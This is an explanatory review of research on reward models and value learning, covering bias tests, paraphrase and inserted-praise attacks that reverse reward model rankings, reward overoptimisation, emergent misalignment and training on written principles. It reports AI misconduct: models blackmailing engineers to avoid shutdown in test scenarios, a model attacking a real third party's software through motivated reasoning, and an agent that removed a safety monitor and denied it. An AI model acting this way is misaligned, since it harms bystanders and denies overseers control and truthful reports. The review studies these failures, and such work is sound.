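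The models may have learned to prefer text that resembles the internet. A language model can be used to score how predictable a text is, and a crude judge could simply pick the more predictable answer. The trained reward model agreed with this crude judge on 70% of the new cases, but with the correct answer on only 66%. One possible reason is that predictable answers were usually better in the training data, so the reward model learned to use predictability as a cue. If so, it should have matched the crude judge more closely after training on data where the cue worked well, but the correlation between the two was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that training favours features that were common in the original internet text, such as an agreeable manner, though they call their evidence weak.

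### Moral norms and stereotypes in 2026

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested newer reward models and examined five of them, all from 2024, in detail. In one test, each case described a situation, a person's intention and two ways of acting on it, one of which broke a social norm. The models were not told the norm, but the five still preferred the action that respected it in 88% to 95% of cases. This format is new for a reward model, but the content was probably familiar, because everyday norms are common in the text that language models learn from.

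Another test asked the models to choose the more pleasant of two situations. They did little better than chance, and the largest was right only 42% of the time. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation, the largest model reached 69%, and the others did as well or better. Part of the apparent failure of moral understanding therefore came from the test, because a reward model scores how well a text answers a prompt, and a pleasant situation is a better answer only if the prompt asks for one.

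The results on stereotypes are stronger evidence against a learned principle. The models chose between a stereotypical sentence and one that went against the stereotype. One of them, Skywork-8B, chose the stereotypical sentence in 64% of the pairs about gender but only 43% of those about race. The two biases nearly cancelled out, so its overall rate of 51% looks neutral. A model that had learned a general principle against stereotyping should have treated both subjects alike.

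ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 labelled scores, showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" in otherwise identical sentences. Yet in another test, it preferred the gender stereotype in two thirds of the pairs. It may have learned to ignore pronouns but not gender more generally.

The models may still have learned their raters' preferences accurately, if those raters objected to racial stereotypes but overlooked gender stereotypes.

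### The same answer in other words

Researchers can also keep the subject fixed and change only the wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly and tries to reverse the ranking without changing the answers' meaning. The method finds the five words or word fragments in each answer that most affect the score, has GPT-4o rephrase them, and repeats this up to 15 times.

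On Anthropic's harmlessness data, paraphrasing reversed 41% of one recent reward model's correct rankings and 38% of another's. A cruder method, which added a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse answer and a warning to the better one, reversed 36% and 33%. A third model, trained specifically for safety, did worse on both tests. Paraphrasing reversed 53% of its correct rankings, and the added sentences reversed 76%.

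The paraphrases came from a deliberate search, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary rewording would change a ranking. The two recent models ranked only 62% to 64% of the original pairs correctly, which suggests that many of the pairs were close and easy to reverse. The added sentences are a less convincing test than the paraphrases, because a person might reasonably trust an answer less if it comes with a warning that it may be misleading. Still, a model that scored answers for their harmlessness should not change its ranking so often because of a few synonyms.

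Schröder and colleagues tested the opposite ability by rewording moral scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the words. The table shows how far a scenario's average rating moved on their scale from −4 to +4.

| Who rated the scenarios | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| People | 2.20 |
| Centaur | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 |

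People disapproved of closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour could get in (−2.36) but didn't mind if it was an elderly mosquito (1.22). GPT-4o-mini rated the two cases almost the same (−3.47 and −3.28). The cases are odd, but the change in meaning is obvious to a person. Value models can therefore change their ratings too little when the meaning changes, as well as too much when only the wording does. A model that relies on words that usually go with a judgment would be likely to make both mistakes.

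### Centaur

Centaur, the most responsive model in the table, is a version of Llama 3.1 that Binz and colleagues released in 2025. They trained it on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments and said it could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". Some of those responses were choices with no moral content, but Centaur, like a value model, is meant to learn from many human choices and predict the next one.

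One of the tests used a two-stage game in which the first choice usually leads to a particular second choice, which may bring a reward. Some people plan by working out which first choice makes the reward likely, while others repeat whatever they did before the last reward. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of Centaur, acknowledges that when Centaur played the game by itself, it produced about the same mixture of these strategies as people do, including ones in between. This is harder than predicting a person's next choice, because Centaur had to continue from its own earlier choices. But the critique points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the planning that some players do.

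*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that a network like Centaur could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people, so its success tells us little about how people think. Critics call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. Schröder and colleagues also summarise objections by Bowers and colleagues, who argue that Centaur hadn't faced difficult tests, that it lacks human limits and so can behave implausibly, and that nobody knows how to extract a psychological theory from it.

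The critics are right that a good fit is weak evidence when the model could have fitted almost anything. Their objection about the missing mechanism is weaker, because a network can learn a mechanism that nobody built into it. Some of the networks trained on orbits learned to represent force very precisely, although their designers had not included it. We can only find out whether Centaur has learned anything similar by testing it on unfamiliar cases or examining its internal activity.

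The reworded scenarios are one such test, and they fall within Centaur's stated aims. Its ratings of these scenarios correlated at 0.61 with people's, compared with 0.64 for the Llama model it was built from, so training on ten million human responses apparently made no difference here. The evidence that Centaur reacts to rewording differently from people is less clear. Its ratings before and after rewording were more alike than people's were (a correlation of 0.83 against 0.54), but with only 30 scenarios this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another test, of whether one line could describe how both people's and Centaur's ratings changed, did find a significant difference.

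### Optimisation finds the errors

New subjects and rewordings reach a reward model more or less by accident, but optimisation selects answers for their high scores. An answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overestimates its quality.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising answers against a reward model affects their quality. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of them, and optimised answers against the proxies. At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score, but then it levelled off and fell while the proxy score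 kept rising.

To measure how much optimisation had taken place, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, it compares the probability after optimisation with the probability before, takes the logarithm of their ratio, and averages this over the answers that the optimised system gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. In best-of-n sampling, it depends only on n, the number of answers to choose from:

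KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is the natural one, and d stands for the square root of KL. The gold score R then followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R starts at zero, the original system's average, and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The number α is the gain per unit of d at the start of best-of-n sampling, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method of optimisation.

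Suppose, with invented values, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. For best-of-n sampling, the curve gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True quality (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/2β, which here is 2, and its height is α²/4β, which is 1. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 16. But the winner's proxy score can only go up as n grows, so a developer who looked only at that score would see steady progress.

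Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The curve is itself a regularity. It describes the rise and fall of the gold score but doesn't show which errors cause it. The experiment shows how a proxy reward model departs from a gold reward model, and people might not disagree with a proxy the way the gold model did.

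Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be too strict or too loose for another. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

### Do larger reward models and more data postpone the decline?

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores in experiments by Gao and colleagues, which tested proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so the improvement came from a smaller β. In the invented example of best-of-n sampling, halving β to 0.125 doubles the best achievable quality and moves the peak from 147 answers to about 24 million.

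More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

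Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality and found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length when they extrapolated. Correcting for length during training did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews this evidence, notes that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion.

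Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data. In their theory, it grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL. More optimisation helps only until K reaches about log M, and after that only more comparisons can raise the gain. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality when the labels had no noise, and about 95% or more when they did.

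Under this formula, the best achievable gain grows slowly as data is added. If the proportion is exact, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by about 25%. Doubling the gain would require quadrupling log M, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

But the theory describes a learner that has no principle. It treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third that nobody has compared. A learner that had found the rule behind the judgments could infer the quality of new answers, so this limit would not apply to it. The reward models in the experiment must have learned something that carries over, because Aouad and colleagues tested them on new prompts and new answers. Their gains still grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. This suggests that the models lacked principles but doesn't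 show it, because other slowly rising curves fitted almost as well. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for its square root.

### Why the largest errors matter most

The score that a reward model gives an answer can be written as

U = V + X

where V is the answer's true value and X is the error. If V and X are independent and both follow bell curves, selecting for a high U still selects for a high V, only less efficiently. Each extra point of score brings, on average, this much true value:

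Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)]

This is the same fraction as in Lucas's spending example. If the two vary equally, half of every extra point is real. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind can make progress slower than it looks but can never make the gold score fall. The gold score did fall, so their proxies must have had a different kind of error.

One possibility is that very large errors are too common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so extreme values are rare but still common enough to matter.

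Suppose a value model overrates one answer in a million by 1,000 points, while its other errors are around 1 point. If a language model learned to give such answers 1% of the time, its average score would rise by about 10 points. Its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.08, less than half the 0.19 that results from choosing the better of two answers. A KL penalty would therefore barely discourage this change, even though 99% of the answers would be the same as before and the rest need not be any good. If the errors followed a bell curve instead, the one-in-a-million answers would be overrated by about 5 points, and giving them 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.05.

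Kwa and colleagues prove that when a value model's errors are heavy-tailed, some language models get an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the original model close to zero, while being no better than the original. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the KL penalty increases true value without limit, provided there is no ceiling on how good an answer can be.

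Tests for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models mostly pointed to light ones. A search found some word sequences with extreme scores, but they were so improbable that producing them 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 for a gain of less than 0.03 points. Nobody can search every possible text, so a rare enormous error could still exist. Developers could rule out such an error by putting a ceiling on the score, but a ceiling causes its own errors where the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in share trading, because the system would no longer distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

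If reward models' errors are light-tailed, the most likely reason for the decline is that the errors are not independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example that is easy to calculate. True value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but for answers within one standard deviation of the average it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average out to zero. If a developer keeps only answers that score above 0, their average true value is 0.56. Raising the bar to 1 improves it to 0.74, but raising it to 3 lowers it to 0.34, because by then nearly all the answers that pass are mediocre ones with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues state that the average goes to 0 as the bar keeps rising. On these numbers it eventually climbs back towards 1, but it can't go past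 that.)

A reward model that relies on a cue will make dependent errors of this kind. If it rewards length, each sentence of filler increases its error and makes the answer worse. A reward model that had learned why people prefer some answers could still make mistakes, but there would be less reason to expect them to accumulate in the direction of optimisation. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured is therefore some evidence that their proxies had learned regularities that held for ordinary answers rather than the gold model's rule.

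### Finding the errors first

Developers can also search for a reward model's errors before optimising against it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a language model trained on people's preferences to write a good answer one piece at a time. At each step, the language model considers only likely continuations and favours those that the reward model scores lowest. This should produce a good answer with an undeservedly low score. A second language model, trained on reversed preferences, favours the highest-scoring continuations to write bad answers with undeservedly high scores.

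They did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model found easiest, added the answers it misjudged to the training data, and trained it again. The new reward model was just as accurate as the original on ordinary pairs. On average, it also lost less accuracy when another language model padded the answers, repeated harmful phrases in them, or put harmful words in capitals or misspelled them. The correction carried over to changes that the researchers had not specifically trained the model on, though all of these changes were to the surface of the text.

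*Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports a similar partial success with a small component that corrects the reward model's score. The component was trained on pairs whose ranking had reversed when praise and warnings were added, and it then restored the right order in 81% of test pairs. When the praise and warnings used completely different words, it restored 69%. For the same reward model, it repaired only about a fifth of the reversals caused by paraphrasing.

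The most direct remedy is to have people judge the new answers that optimisation produces and retrain the reward model on those judgments, which brings the answers into its training range. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeating this slows overoptimisation, but each round improves performance less than the one before.

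## Does pretraining on human text already supply the principles?

Developers build reward models from language models that can already predict human writing well. That writing includes advice columns, court rulings, novels and philosophy, so a language model may represent what people value before it is trained on any preference comparisons. Preference training would then only have to select that existing representation.

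Selecting a concept the network already represents could take very little data. As an invented example, suppose a network represents a million concepts, one of which is what people value, and each judgment rules out half of those that remain. Twenty judgments would be enough, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. If raters choose wrongly a quarter of the time, each judgment carries about 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, and the number needed rises to more than a hundred. Developers usually collect many thousands of judgments. But judgments about ordinary cases can't distinguish between concepts that agree on those cases.

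### Alignment by default

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth made a version of this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He starts with a reason to doubt it. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict all their behaviour, so it would contain their values in some sense, but nobody could point to the part that represents those values. The same would be true of the trees in a forest simulated this way. Yet networks trained only to predict often do have a part that responds to trees, sometimes a single neuron.

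Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary of whatever information about a thing is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no detectable difference at a distance. A network can't track every molecule, so it needs such summaries to predict well. Wentworth expects "human" to be a natural abstraction too, with values as one part of it, much as a branching pattern is part of a tree. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values in some simple way.

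The step from trees to values is the weaker part of this argument. A photograph shows how a tree branches, but people's behaviour reflects their mistakes as well as their values. Wentworth is still confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he is now less sure that human values themselves are. A network could represent lives and rights well without representing how people trade one against the other, and the two models of the rescue plans differed on that trade-off.

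Human feedback, used in the next stage of training, is always an imperfect proxy for what people value. Wentworth suggests that noise in the feedback could help. If the network already has a simple representation of human values, it can use that to predict most of the feedback, and the noise may hide where the raters' choices differ from it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters' choices depart systematically from their values on 2% of pairs. On those pairs, they pick the worse answer 75% of the time, while a model of their values predicts 25%. A model of how raters really choose would fit each of those pairs better, by about 0.8 bits on average. Suppose also that this model takes 100 more bits to describe, because pretraining has not already supplied it. A learner that weighs fit against simplicity will then keep the model of values until it has seen about 126 such pairs, which takes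 about 6,300 comparisons in total. With more data of the same kind, it will switch to the model that reproduces the raters' mistakes.

The feedback therefore has to be good enough for the learner to find the concept of human values, but not good enough for it to work out how the raters decide. Wentworth accepts that such feedback may not exist. He gave this stage a 10–20% chance of success if the first stage worked, and the whole path about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He thought it would most likely fail because developers would try many training objectives and keep the systems that seemed to work, which selects for apparent rather than actual success.

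These figures are one person's guesses from before ChatGPT existed. Even so, the argument gives a reason to doubt that more comparisons always help. It also partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that simplicity can't separate what people want from how they fail to get it. Their measure of simplicity started from a blank programming language. A pretrained network may already have concepts that make the sensible explanation shorter than the absurd ones, though nobody has shown that it does.

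### Learning values as networks learn faces

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) makes a more intuitive case for optimism. It responds to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that human value is fragile because leaving out one component could ruin everything else. A future designed without regard for boredom, for example, might repeat one excellent moment forever. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks human. Yet networks that generate faces almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Grace thinks that leaving out boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory, and that networks trained on many examples would make smaller errors.

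Grace also doubts that small errors would be disastrous. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions by reflecting in different ways, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. Putting an AI system with values inside that region in charge might be no worse than putting another person in charge. Grace can't think of values close enough to human values to survive a lot of training that would still be catastrophic. Cross and colleagues constructed such cases with their spiked value functions, but considered them unnatural.

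Critics reply that a face generator produces typical faces, while developers use a value model to find answers with high scores. Suppose that one generated picture in 10,000 is a green blob that a face-scoring model rates above every real face. A single picture will almost certainly show a normal face, but the highest-scoring picture out of 50,000 will be a blob more than 99% of the time. Networks can therefore be very good at faces in Grace's sense and still have errors that a search will find. Gao and colleagues found such errors when they optimised answers against reward models.

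An optimist can respond that developers need not search so hard, and could instead have a system produce plans that are fairly good and typical of what people do. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning encourages roughly this. The approach works well for faces, because a good picture of a face is also a typical one. It works less well when the best answer is unlike anything people have written, because staying close to typical answers then lowers quality. The faces argument is therefore more convincing for systems that imitate good conduct than for systems that search for the best possible outcome.

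People are much better at judging faces than at judging plans. Grace once saw a generated face made of neon green goo and immediately noticed the flaw. A plan with a hidden flaw may look fine to everyone who rates it, so the raters would not provide the kind of corrections that make face generators reliable.

Another reply is that AI systems will learn human values but that this is not enough. A capable system will model what people value because doing so improves its predictions, just as modeling chemistry does. But it could represent those values without pursuing them, as a con artist can know what his victims care about and still cheat them. This doesn't refute Wentworth, who argues that training might make a system pursue the values it represents, but it makes representing human values weak evidence of good conduct. The distinction hardly arises for a reward model, which only scores answers,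 but it matters for the language model that developers train on those scores.

### Love and freedom

If preference training mostly selects from what pretraining supplied, reward models built on different language models should inherit those models' differences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this on ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They expanded the earlier one-word test, in which one reward model had favoured "love" and another "freedom", to 54 versions of the question. Half asked for something like the greatest thing ever, and half for the worst.

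They then compared how the models ranked words from lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, as it should if the scores reflect what the models favour and not just which words they score highly in general.

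Among the ten highest-scoring words, more were about communion than agency in both groups, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. They averaged 5 words about communion and none about agency, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

Christian and colleagues also found differences on other moral dimensions, but some are harder to interpret. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based ones did, both as the greatest thing and as the worst thing. A model that valued authority more should have ranked those words lower as the worst thing. Similarly, the Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher in both cases. For words about care, the difference between the models reversed as expected.

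The difference in agency and communion was already there before preference training. Small versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same contrast in how likely they were to give each word as an answer. It appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the original versions trained only to predict text.

They also asked what reward would turn one language model into the other. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. The logarithm of the change in probability therefore reveals the reward, apart from its scale and a constant. To compare Llama with Gemma, the researchers weighted this logarithm by how often the models would actually give the answer:

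score = average of the two probabilities × log(probability under Llama / probability under Gemma)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Llama answers "Freedom" 60% of the time and Gemma 10%. The score is 0.35 × log 6, or about 0.63. Now suppose some meaningless text has a probability of one in a million under Llama and one in a trillion under Gemma. The logarithm of that ratio is much larger, 13.8, but the score is only 0.000007. Without the weighting, such text would rank above the real answers.

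For the small versions of Llama and Gemma, "Freedom" had the highest of these scores among more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion). The gap generally widened as the models got larger, so these results give no sign that better predictors converge on the same answer.

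### How much preference data removes the difference?

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models' scores was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. The Gemma-based model had raised its scores for words like "choice", and the Llama-based model had raised its scores for words like "families", but the two models' scores still differed.

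A second set of experiments used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection. More data reduced the gap, but largely overcoming it took about 100,000 comparisons or more, which is more than PRISM contains. Even this amount was not enough for reward models built on Qwen, a family of Chinese language models. These reward models favoured communion more strongly than Gemma-based models did. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a striking gap. However, their training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, so it may have preserved the values as well.

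A likely reason is that most comparisons give little evidence about whether freedom matters more than love. A rater who prefers a correct program to a broken one doesn't settle that question, so the answer comes from the language model's inductive bias. The result supports the optimists' claim that a reward model builds on concepts from pretraining. But it counts against the hope that pretraining on human text supplies one set of human values, since Llama and Gemma both learned from human text and ended up with different emphases.

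The study doesn't show which emphasis is closer to people's, because it compared the models with one another and not with human answers. People also disagree about freedom and love, so both groups of models might fall within Grace's region of acceptable values. One-word answers are also a narrow test, because a language model that completes "the greatest thing ever" with "Freedom" may have a good concept of what people value but be predicting a different speaker. Still, a developer who chooses Llama over Gemma for its performance also chooses one ranking of values over another, probably without meaning to.

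### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a language model on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. An optimist could take this as evidence that the model has a general moral concept. If the model represents many different wrongs as instances of one thing, training it towards one wrong could push it towards all of them. The same concept might then let a few good examples improve its conduct everywhere.

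Broad changes in behaviour after narrow training do not by themselves show that a network has learned principles, because adopting a persona could have the same effect. In novels, news reports and online arguments, people who do one kind of harm often do others and talk in recognisable ways. A network that learned these associations might respond to narrow training by writing like such a character. It would then be relying on a regularity in how certain kinds of people behave, which resembles Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that training favours familiar features of internet text. The training might also, for example, weaken a general habit of caution without involving any concept of right and wrong.

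The explanations lead to different predictions when harmful content and a villainous manner occur separately. Suppose developers train one copy of a language model on sound advice in a menacing tone, and another on harmful advice in the voice of a kind doctor. If a persona explains the spread, the first copy might start to behave badly in other areas, even though its training advice was harmless. If a general moral concept explains it, the second copy should change more. The test would be imperfect, since the second copy might adopt the persona of a doctor who only pretends to be kind.

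A concept can be general without being a principle. Judgments based on it might hardly change when one altered word reverses the meaning of an act, as was the case with GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

### When a model's judgment and conduct differ

A language model can also judge a case correctly and then act against that judgment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found an example in July 2026 while testing AI systems' hacking skills. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by people uninvolved in the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

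Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and gave the model increasing evidence that its target was a real, unrelated person. With more evidence, the model more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm someone and was outside its task, but its attack rate did not fall. It still attacked in every run when given all 16 pieces of evidence.

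An explicit instruction not to attack, added to that evidence, had a much larger effect, although the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. If a principle against harming people had governed its conduct, learning that the target was a real person should have been enough to stop it, but it was mostly the direct prohibition that did so.

The model often concluded, on bad grounds, that its target was simulated. Attacking a simulated person harms nobody, so the model may have acted on a false belief rather than against its values. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that its clearly invalid arguments always favoured that conclusion, which they regard as evidence of motivated reasoning. A principle offers little protection if the model reaches whatever factual conclusion lets it finish the task.

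Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in circumstances where the models said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. The one model that did not attack, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, may have done better partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. All the experiments involved hacking challenges, so they don't show how common the gap is in other settings.

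The result somewhat supports the reply that a system can know what people value without acting on it. Moral questions test a model's judgments, which can be right even when its conduct is wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

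## Does training on stated principles make a model apply them to new cases?

Developers can write principles down and train a model on the text, rather than rely on the model to infer them from judgments. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

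OpenAI is still exploring new training methods to help models learn the five core values in its Model Spec and will share results later, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

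In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Like the 190 pairs of rescue plans, these examples fit more than one principle.

### Turning a rule into a training signal

In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, written principles replace some of the human raters. A language model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a principle, and rewrites the answer. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. A language model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and developers train a reward model on these choices, as they would on human comparisons.

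The reward model is trained only on which answer was preferred, not on the principle used to choose it. The constitution makes labels cheaper and records their purpose, but the reward model can still learn a shortcut. For example, if the answers that best protect privacy tend to open with an apology, it might learn to reward apologies.

Developers can avoid this by supplying the principle when scoring. OpenAI does this to test whether its models follow the Spec. A language model grades each conversation using the Spec and a rubric that sets the boundary of acceptable conduct, and gives a score from 1 to 7 with a reason. OpenAI takes the median of five such scores. This is a test rather than a reward model, but a developer could train on scores produced the same way and change the rule without collecting new comparisons. The grader still has to interpret the rule. When its scores differ from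 human labels, OpenAI's reviewers check whether the mistake lies in the rubric, the grader's interpretation of it, or the human label.

A third design keeps the principle explicit throughout. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a simulated agent that must carry a package across a narrow bridge. If the agent fails to help someone who has fallen into the river, a judge (a simple program in the experiments) gives it the reason it missed, and the agent adds a rule that a person in the water must be rescued. Further feedback can set which rule takes priority when two conflict. A reasoning program then applies the rules and calls on other parts of the agent to carry them out, so by design the agent can't learn a rule and then fail to apply it.

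The agent still has to recognise the facts that trigger a rule, which is easy when the only such facts are whether people are on a bridge or in a river. A language model has to work out from ordinary text whether a case involves deception or harm. No constitution can list every form these take, and particularists would add that the list is endless.

### Examples with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic found that language models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of preventing this in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of scenario that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

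| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

To get answers with more reasoning, the researchers generated them with an added instruction, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of examples, which differed mainly in how much it explained its choice.

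The advice data are better evidence of generalisation because in them the model only advises a person facing a dilemma, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests.

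It is less clear that the reasons caused the improvement. Answers written under the extra instruction may have differed in other ways, such as how firmly they rejected deception. As a final step, Claude also rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The unrewritten answers also came from a model instructed to follow the constitution and presumably contained reasons too, so a mediocre explanation doesn't seem to be enough.

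In one of the failures, Kutasov and colleagues used the reward model from Claude's own training to select good examples. This gave worse results than having a language model check each example for misconduct. They think the reward model captured proper behaviour poorly in this setting. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so scenarios in which an AI system acts on its own were probably outside the range of the reward model's training data.

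### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used written explanations to determine which value a model would learn from examples of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The examples were consistent with a preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or just a taste in cheese.

Researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model on synthetic documents, with each copy's documents describing a different spec. One spec attributed a set of cheese preferences to affordability, and the other attributed the same preferences to a liking for American culture. Both copies then received identical training on examples of those preferences. Afterwards, the first tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural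 questions. The documents had less effect without the cheese examples.

The text supplied an inductive bias that the examples lacked. It worked equally well for either value, so the experiment shows that developers can choose how a model extends a set of judgments, but this doesn't mean the model learns why people made those judgments. If the people who gave the examples liked cream cheese because it spreads easily, both copies would have learned the wrong reason.

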